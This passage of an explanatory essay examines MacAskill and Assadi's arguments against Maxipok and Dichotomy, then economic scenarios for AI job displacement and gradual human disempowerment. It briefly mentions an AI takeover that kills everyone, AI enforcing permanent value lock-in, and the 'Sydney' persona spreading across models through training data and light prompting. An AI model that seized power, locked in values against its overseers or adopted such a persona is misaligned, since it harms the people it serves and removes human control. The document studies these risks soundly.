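In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned Bostrom's remark into a precise thesis, which they call Dichotomy, and argued against it. Dichotomy concerns the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. Under this thesis, the distribution of that difference across possible futures is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". A lot of probability lies near zero, a lot lies in a region of high value, and little lies between. This is a stronger claim than an ordinary two-peaked forecast, because it also means that nothing we do could make an outcome between the peaks likely.

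### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action x with a baseline b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. P_x is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs if the person takes action x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe occurs. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value of an action is P times K, and its gain over the baseline is

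ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs.

Their main example shows how the two can conflict. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. This government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. With K_b set at 1, P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so the world government makes things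 worse by 0.04. Someone who followed Maxipok would still choose it. With these numbers, the world government is worth having only if it lowers the value of the future by less than 1%.

MacAskill and Assadi argue against a precise version of Maxipok that applies to the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. It says that if an action's overall impact is close to the greatest possible, its existential impact is nearly as close to the greatest possible. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

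Dichotomy supports this rule if people can meaningfully change the odds of catastrophe and if futures within a cluster hardly differ in value. The second condition has to be very strict. If the upper cluster contains every future worth between 90% and 100% of the best, the world government in the example could leave the future inside that cluster and still not be worth creating. If people can change the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, futures in the upper cluster must differ in value by much less than 1% for the differences not to matter.

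### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom himself supported Dichotomy by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations might, over time, approach the best path. A society good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would then eventually achieve perhaps 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi call this a wide basin of attraction.

Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the whole world. He could learn what is morally best and not care. If moral knowledge forced people to act on it, he could refuse to hear the arguments. Cultural evolution wouldn't constrain him, since he would have no competitors. Even without a dictator, people could misjudge what is good, or decisions made long before could prevent them from acting on it.

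A more careful case for convergence starts from how people spend great wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds the same amount. Someone with a very weak moral preference might have f(x) = ln x and g(y) = 0.001y. This person spends the first 1,000 units of wealth on themselves and everything beyond that on moral causes. If they have a million units, 99.9% goes to moral causes. If future people are rich enough, even those with slight moral preferences could devote most of the universe's resources to moral causes.

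However, some selfish desires don't fade in this way. A person may want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. The wish to be the richest person alive fades once someone achieves it, but if many people share it, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. Moral causes can also be mistaken, and a universe full of temples to one group's god might have little value.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied to the worry about mistaken causes. The commenter distinguished people who want to do whatever is right from people who want something specific, such as helping chickens. People in the first group are unsure what is right, but mathematical results known as agreement theorems suggest that their views will converge as they pool their evidence, so the futures they create should resemble one another. However, standard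 agreement theorems assume that people start from the same prior probabilities, and people who disagree about ethics may not share them. The reply also doesn't apply to the dictator who doesn't care.

### Does value have a ceiling?

If there is a limit to how good the future can be, and most surviving civilisations get close to it, there will be a cluster of very good futures without any convergence. One theory of this kind adds up everyone's wellbeing and puts the total through a function that levels off:

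V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)).

Here o is an outcome, vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i in that outcome, and f is a function that always increases but never exceeds a fixed limit. The hyperbolic tangent is one such function. It equals 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3, so tripling the total from 1 to 3 raises the value by less than a third.

The idea has intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, war has ended and nature has recovered. Few people would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something better, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

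However, the ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already reached it, or there would be little to gain from survival. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may also make almost no difference to how people who accept it should act. If alien civilisations are numerous, humans can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range any smooth curve is nearly a straight line.

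Suffering is a more serious difficulty. It is hard to believe that badness has a limit, because a hellish world always seems to become much worse if it doubles in size. If only goodness is limited, futures include a long tail of terrible ones instead of forming two clusters, and making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could be the best thing anyone can do. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star is already nearly as good as a future can be, a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills them all with suffering is enough to make human survival bad in expectation, which is the opposite of what Maxipok's supporters want.

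The commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that such futures are likely, since people could choose to die if their lives were worse than death. He made an exception for suffering that someone inflicts on purpose as a threat. But farm animals can't make that choice, and future digital minds might not be able to either if other people owned them.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) look for a version of the theory on which very good futures are easy to reach. They consider capping the value of the difference humanity makes, which excludes aliens from the calculation. If such a theory scores good and bad things separately and weighs them equally, one star system's worth of suffering can keep a civilisation that spans the universe below half of the best possible value. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap, great futures do become easy to reach, but the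 results are strange. A million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness could cancel out, and adding one utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

### Is the best use of resources far better than the rest?

Outcomes could also fall into two clusters if the best things people can make with matter and energy are vastly better than everything else. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be a computer that generates pleasure as efficiently as physics allows. A civilisation that made anything else would have close to none of the value of one that made valorium.

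They call this claim the extremity of the best and test it by comparing two groups of resource uses. The first group contains uses at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of the uses that people are likely to make. The second contains all other uses that aren't harmful. The claim is true if the average value of the second group is less than a thousandth of the average value of the first.

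The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless does not show that the long-term future will be either near its best or nearly worthless. People make things on purpose, so the rarity of an arrangement is little evidence about whether they will produce it. For example, almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet carmakers produce cars.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some studies suggest that pleasant feelings behave similarly. Both patterns could hold if pleasure levels off within one kind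 of experience, such as eating ice cream, while another kind, such as holding one's newborn child, is far more intense.

People's choices count somewhat against the claim. Most people would probably hesitate to give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by almost ten years of neutral experience. Yet the three days would be worth more if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as those moments. However, evolution may have made human joy unusually weak. A few minutes can end an animal's chances of reproducing but can't improve them as much, so our ancestors had more to gain from feeling terrible pain than from feeling equally strong joy. Minds with a different history might feel far more intense pleasure than we can imagine.

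MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Five months earlier, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought it likely that a few uses of resources are much better than almost all others. Their argument didn't require differences that extreme, because they were only trying to show that great futures are a narrow target.

### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly great if it achieves at least 50%. They set the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and define how much other futures are worth by comparing them with gambles. For example, if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is preferable to getting some other future for certain, that other future is worth less than half as much as the best.

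Much could go wrong without anyone noticing. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people in past societies, including some of the victims, often failed to see that slavery or the subjugation of women was wrong. Future people could fill the universe with blissful machines and later learn that friendship and knowledge were what mattered, or they could make the opposite mistake. They could mistreat digital minds, or give them so many votes that they displace human values. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a perfect society would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible if it stayed in the Milky Way, because people could affect some 20 billion galaxies.

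In a simple model of how such errors combine, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures score at least half that.

This model gives only one peak, at the bottom of the scale, with futures becoming rarer towards the top. A second peak would appear only if some civilisations worked out what the best future was and aimed for it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* expects something like this. He thinks people could make nearly optimal use of whatever share of resources is guided by thorough moral reflection, and that without such reflection the future would probably be worth little more than zero.

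*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates how extreme the model's implications are. With hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth less than 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. Improving the future would then be astronomically more important than ensuring survival, even if efforts to improve it had only a tiny chance of success. In the simple model, 67 factors are enough to bring the average below 10⁻²⁰. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the number of independent ways to fail, which nobody knows.

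Life in a future with a value near zero need not be bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a world could be wildly better than today's and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is feasible.

### Dividing the universe

Different groups may control different parts of the future, and MacAskill and Assadi think this undermines Dichotomy even if valorium exists. If one group holds 40% of all resources and turns them into valorium, while the others produce a thousandth as much value per unit, the future is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 40% of the best. If that group's share could be anything from 0% to 100%, the future's value could fall anywhere from near zero to the best possible. A ceiling on value doesn't fully avoid the problem, because some groups may use their share to produce suffering.

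The division can also happen within one person's budget, if they spend part of it on themselves and part on what is good. People could influence these shares beforehand. Helping a group with better values claim slightly more territory would improve the future a little without preventing any catastrophe.

The commenter who raised the agreement theorems replied that division could support Dichotomy if the number of groups is very large. This follows from averaging. Suppose each group has an equal share and an even chance of making valorium, independently of the others. With four groups, the standard deviation of the total is 25 percentage points, so many outcomes are possible. With 10,000 groups, it is half a percentage point, so nearly every surviving future is worth about 50% of the best, and the only other cluster is extinction.

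But laws, religions and technologies that spread before the division would affect every group, so the groups' choices would be correlated and the total could vary widely. People could also raise every group's chance of making valorium from 50% to 51%, which would improve the surviving future by 2%, more than the world government in the example gained by removing a 1% risk of extinction. A narrow peak therefore supports Maxipok only if people cannot move it.

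### Uncertainty about what is valuable

The arguments for Dichotomy are uncertain, and MacAskill and Assadi think this counts against it. If someone gives some credence to a theory on which the value of futures falls into two clusters and some to a theory on which it varies smoothly, the average of the two distributions puts plenty of probability on futures of middling value.

Someone who accepts Dichotomy can reply that theories with higher stakes should count for more. Suppose one theory values futures anywhere from 0 to 10, and another values them at either about 0 or about 1,000. On a common scale, every value from the first theory falls in the bottom 1%. The combined distribution then has two clusters again, even if the person finds both theories equally plausible.

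Whether this works depends on how to compare amounts of value between moral theories, which philosophers haven't agreed on. Moorhouse and MacAskill give illustrative scores for four futures:

| Future | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

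Averaging the rows with equal weight makes common-sense utopia worth about 0.53, in the gap that should be nearly empty if Dichotomy is true. But averaging this way assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every theory, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is implausible. When astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the best feasible future became far better on theories without a ceiling. Anyone using this method would have had to shrink the weight of such a theory by a factor of a billion to keep its best future at 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that theories without a ceiling should probably count for more, which would move common-sense utopia back towards zero.

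MacAskill and Assadi accept that the reply has some force for the extremity of the best, on certain ways of comparing theories, but object that it leads to fanaticism. If a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than most others outweighs a more modest theory, then one on which it is 100,000 times better should outweigh that, and one on which it is ten billion times better should outweigh both. Confidence in these theories doesn't seem to fall fast enough to cancel the rising stakes, so the expected value of the best use grows without limit.

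The reply is weaker for the other supports. On all five methods of comparison considered, the best futures are no better under a theory that caps value than under one that doesn't. Objective moral truths could exist without people acting on them, so convergence doesn't necessarily have higher stakes even if it requires such truths.

The fanaticism objection shows that the high-stakes reply would also support unacceptable conclusions, but it doesn't show how to compare theories. Division of resources is the stronger objection to Dichotomy because it applies even if the high-stakes theory is true.

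### Which changes would last?

Maxipok could still be a good rule even if Dichotomy is false, because perhaps dictatorships, wars and changes in values all fade over millions of years and only extinction is permanent. *Past and future trajectory changes*, which covers ways to improve the long-term future other than preventing catastrophe, requires these improvements to be permanent, or "sticky".

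MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument supports a narrower rule, which is to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI takeover that killed everyone could still leave behind such a civilisation, one made up of machines. The narrower rule would therefore give little reason to work on AI alignment, which many supporters of Maxipok consider a top priority.

They also think many outcomes besides extinction could be permanent. Lock-in means civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or starts on a path towards one. They consider it at least as likely as extinction this century, and describe two ways it could happen. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their current goals against the originals. Groups that settle space could also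 keep whatever they claim first, if the distances between stars make star systems much easier to defend than to attack.

Short-lived events could determine which values become permanent. For example, a dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and acquire advanced AI within those twenty years.

The commenter who defended convergence doubted that AI could lock in values so completely. An AI that keeps learning may change its understanding of the concepts in its goals, and one that sometimes acts at random could eventually break the lock-in by chance. Small yearly chances of escape add up, as small yearly risks of destruction do. Lock-in over millions of years therefore requires a yearly chance of escape close to zero. Exact copies and backups might achieve this, but no human institution has come close.

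The value of preventing extinction also depends on how long humanity survives afterwards. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it less valuable, because people who survive one danger will probably die from the next. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing only this century's risk raises it to v/r, a gain of v, or one century's worth of value, however high r is. Preventing extinction now therefore has astronomical value only if later centuries are much safer.

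### Replies from defenders of Maxipok

Some replies to *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum accept much of its case against Dichotomy but deny that this refutes Maxipok. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom had called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. Such a rule can fail in the world-government case and still work better than its rivals in most other cases. According to this commenter, MacAskill and Assadi attack a much stronger claim than Bostrom made, show that better actions can exist, and then recommend alternatives without arguing that people who pursued them would do more good.

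The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most kinds of lock-in that move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. A loss that large counts as an existential catastrophe, so preventing it already falls under Maxipok. An even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a worthless one would be an exception, but exceptions might be rare enough for Maxipok to remain useful.

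This is a better defence of Maxipok than strict Dichotomy is, and it narrows the practical disagreement. Both sides would try to stop a permanent tyranny that destroyed most of the future's value. They would differ over losses of 5% or 30%, which fall short of a catastrophe, but preventing them could still matter more than slightly reducing the risk of extinction. The commenter gave no evidence that moderate losses are rare.

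Another commenter defended Maxipok because it is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) proposed debating a similar question: whether any way of improving the future has moral support as wide as preventing extinction does.

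Several of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this problem by postponing the choice of values. Governments could make treaties on space and digital minds expire unless renewed, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space. MacAskill also favours aiming for what he calls viatopia, a temporary state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best future, instead of choosing one now. But *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that he thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may not be able to reliably improve the long-term future. For instance, a treaty that expired after twenty years would not prevent a later lock-in.

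## Job loss and loss of influence while people still control AI

AI could do everything its owners ask and still leave many people without work, income or a say in how their society runs. Such a future would fall between the two peaks of utopia and extinction. It counts against a bimodal view of the long run only if it lasts, because a few bad decades could still lead to either extreme.

### How automation raises output and displaces workers

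*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the model behind the three scenarios for 2030 mentioned earlier, but gives no probabilities for them. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the Claude models. Korinek and colleagues also used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and they based their estimate of AI's current reach partly on records of how people use it.

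In the model, work consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. AI can augment a worker, who then gets more done, or automate the task. Both lower the cost of the task and so raise output, but they differ in who gets paid. A firm still pays a lawyer who uses AI to review contracts faster, but if an AI system reviews them alone, the whole payment goes to the system's owner, even if the firm saves only a little by switching.

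The gain in productivity is roughly the product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks within AI's reach, the share of that work for which people actually use AI, and the gain each time they use it. In the substantial scenario this is

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, and corresponds to 57% more output for the same cost.) The formula gives the same answer whether AI assists workers or replaces them. Replacement matters for how many tasks workers lose, which is

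share of work that involves AI × share of it that AI automates × (1 − new human tasks per automated task).

In the substantial scenario, workers lose 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or nearly 7%, of their tasks. In the extreme scenario they lose 0.30 × 0.90 × 1, or 27%.

Augmentation can displace workers too. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which means that when a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to others, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to the others. About half of the labour that AI saves therefore goes into doing more of the same task, and the workers who supplied the other half must find other work. The low elasticity also protects workers, because tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks and receive a larger share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

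Displaced workers can't move freely to those tasks. The model divides occupations into a cognitive group (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, about 62% of employment) and a group for everyone else, such as electricians and carers. AI directly affects only the cognitive group, so many of the people it displaces have to find work in the other one. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switches between the groups. In the extreme scenario, searching for work in the other group is only 4% as effective as searching equally hard in one's own, compared with 17% in normal times. Unemployment rises when people lose cognitive jobs faster than they can find work in other occupations.

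The supply of capital determines who receives the gains. If firms can quickly build all the machines and data centres they want, the return on capital stays at its usual level and the whole gain goes to wages. If building is slow, the owners of scarce machines can charge more for them. Approximately,

change in the average wage = productivity gain ÷ labour's share − ⅔ × rise in the rental price of capital.

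In the substantial scenario this is 5.4% − ⅔ × 4.5%, or about 2.4%. The owners of capital get more than half of what workers could have gained.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The figures below are for the start of 2030, with GDP and wages relative to a world without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work that AI automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
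| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds the equivalent of ten months of ordinary economic growth over four years, and few people would notice a change in the job market. In the substantial scenario, annual growth reaches 5.4%, compared with 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labour share of income falls by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

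In the extreme scenario, labour receives 45% of income instead of about 60%, but the economy is 32% larger, so total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. All the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, while other workers together gain nearly as much money as cognitive workers lose. Overall unemployment exceeds the peak of just under 10% that it reached after the 2008 financial crisis.

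The unemployment figures depend heavily on how fast wages fall. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive wages close half of the gap to the level that would employ everyone. If wages fell at once in the extreme scenario, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages closed a tenth of the gap each year, they would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The supply of capital matters as much. If it were a third as responsive as they assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9% lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at the usual return, it would be 30% higher.

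Most of what the model omits would make the job market worse. It leaves out the further job losses that can follow when unemployed people spend less. It also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030, and any speedup in automation from AI research. In the model, workers who switch occupations earn the full wage of their new group immediately, although displaced workers in past studies took pay cuts of 10 to 20% when they found new jobs. The model also has no catastrophic risks, politics, recessions or financial crises. However, it also omits the value of what people do with AI at home, outside the paid economy, which would make the outcome better.

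### Employment data so far

Data up to mid-2026 don't show which of the three scenarios is closest to reality, and nearly all the differences between them appear after 2027. Korinek and colleagues think the small effects so far could mean either that AI will remain a modest influence or that a much larger change has barely begun. They cite Census Bureau data showing that only 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025.

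*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

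Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and they didn't cut base pay. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it as an assistant.

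Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and give several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they control for the education levels of occupations. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. However, US government administrative records show a similar pattern by age and industry.

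The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for two rival explanations, higher interest rates and remote work. Higher rates may have hurt the industries that use AI most, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Firms could also have stopped hiring beginners because people can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, where beginners may be harder to train. Neither would explain why young workers lost ground specifically where people use AI for automation.

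Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing about the 2025 version of the study, accept that young workers are struggling but think it is a mistake to blame AI. The timing partly supports their doubts. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and firms needed time to adopt it.

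According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that hiring weakened for reasons largely unrelated to AI. It doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI, because education is a much cruder measure of exposure than occupation.

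Some evidence from individual firms suggests that adopting AI can increase entry-level employment. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But firms that were already expanding may have been more likely to buy AI, and growing firms can take business from rivals, which then cut staff.

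Payroll data for full-time employees also exclude freelancers, whom clients can stop hiring without laying anyone off. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, cites a study in which freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21% between 2023 and 2025. The payroll data are still strong evidence against mass displacement in the United States by mid-2026, but weaker evidence that AI has reduced the hiring of beginners.

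### What makes displacement harmful

The faster cognitive employment falls, the more of the decline has to come from layoffs. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 21.5% in three and a half years. The same decline over 20 years would be about 1.2% a year. In normal times, about 7% of cognitive workers leave a job and become unemployed each year, so firms could shrink at that rate by not replacing everyone who leaves. But this protects existing workers at the expense of newcomers, much like the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

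A slow transition helps displaced workers only if there is other work for them. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new human tasks appeared roughly as fast as old ones were automated in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. In the extreme scenario, no new tasks appear, and other workers earn a third more mainly because AI can't yet do their jobs, though capable robots would compete for those jobs too.

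Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models in which machines can do essentially all work. In the simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for people, and output is

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B are what each produces. Labour's share of income is BL/(AK + BL), which approaches zero as machines build more machines. Suppose workers produce 60 units and machines 40, and machine output doubles every year while workers' output stays the same. After ten years, machines produce 40,960 units and labour's share is about 0.15%. Workers earn exactly what they did before, but the economy would hardly shrink if they all stopped working.

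Under other assumptions, wages rise or fall. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise rapidly, because plentiful machines make whatever people do differently more valuable. Wages can fall if investors move capital away from the equipment that people use. In one model, capital goes either into robots that work alone or into tools for workers. Once robots are worth building, wages are proportional to

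B × A^(−α/(1−α)),

where A is now the efficiency of robots, B measures technology that makes workers more productive, and α is the weight of tools in the work people do. If α is one third, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts wages by about 29% unless B also rises.

People may remain in demand for work that customers value having a human do, such as childcare, sport, art and religious services. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them. But economic theory can't predict how much people would earn from such work. Trammell and Korinek also argue that rising wages give firms a growing incentive to automate. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, they will eventually be cheaper than people, even without a sudden leap in AI. The remaining human tasks therefore probably offer only temporary protection,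 although it could last a long time.

Once most income comes from capital, a household's fortunes depend on what it owns. In the extreme scenario in which everyone keeps their job, a household that without AI would have received 60% of its income from average wages and 40% from capital would be about 38% richer. A household that lived on average wages alone would gain about 10%, and one that lived on cognitive wages would lose 11.5%.

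Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' total income at its level without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. Compensation is much harder if AI replaces many workers but saves little money. In one such case, with scarce capital, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers as large as those in the extreme scenario have no precedent as a response to new technology. American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports mostly received no such compensation.

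### Losing influence step by step

Workers can demand a share of the gains partly because employers and governments need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that automation could remove this source of influence. People would then gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government, without an AI takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but mainly because none of the systems can run without human labour and thought. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer earns money from a job too. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If machines replaced workers, most people would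 lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

People could lose jobs and influence even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its enemies. Employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. If young people expect machines to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, so human skill may decline before machines can do the work.

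Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Growth is rapid and life may be comfortable, so the loss is easy to miss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, though entertainment could still be almost free. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, and markets might stop producing necessities that are less profitable than computing.

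The argument also covers culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the damage an idea could do, since a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could spread such ideas without human followers. "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, is an early example of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers now usually train their products to avoid the personality. The example shows that such patterns can spread among machines, but it is weak evidence that people will lose control of their culture.

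Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence the government and public opinion that people might expect to restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same with much more money.

### States that no longer need workers

Governments have had practical reasons to treat their citizens well. They needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the historian Charles Tilly argued that this need encouraged more inclusive government. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed within two generations.

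Rentier states get most of their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people's work. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and have less need to listen to anyone else. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies could be in a similar position.

Automation would also remove a more basic limit on power. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police and army, and they can let others overthrow him or refuse to shoot at a crowd. A government with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could need far fewer police and soldiers, and could predict protests and stop them before they grew. An oil state still depends on human soldiers, so the comparison with rentier states may understate the danger.

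Such power could end up with a small group of people or with AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise AI systems, which might make so many decisions that politicians and owners no longer understand them. But as long as people control AI and property law holds, its profits belong to someone, and the economy produces what the people spending those profits want. If a few owners or officials receive most of the profits, the outcome resembles Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia. An economy would stop serving human wishes altogether only if even the owners lost control, so that outcome is less likely than power becoming concentrated in human hands.

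### Votes and public ownership

One objection is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Most pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Oil wealth doesn't always weaken democracy either. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a publicly owned fund.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians would rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, and voters would struggle to judge the results. A government that no longer depended on its citizens would also lose less by ignoring them or weakening their rights. Pensioners are only a partial counterexample, because they live in states that still depend on younger workers, many of whom have parents to support and expect to retire themselves. Norway's case suggests that institutions matter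 most if they are strong before the money arrives.

If the public owned AI companies or a large investment fund, and every citizen received an equal share of the profits, a falling labour share would no longer make most people poorer. Kulveit and colleagues object that people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it, while it gains power over them, so redistribution moves the problem from the economy to politics. Their objection is weaker if citizens own shares that the government can't easily take away. But a government that controlled an automated army could change property law, so the security of private ownership depends on the limits on that government's power.

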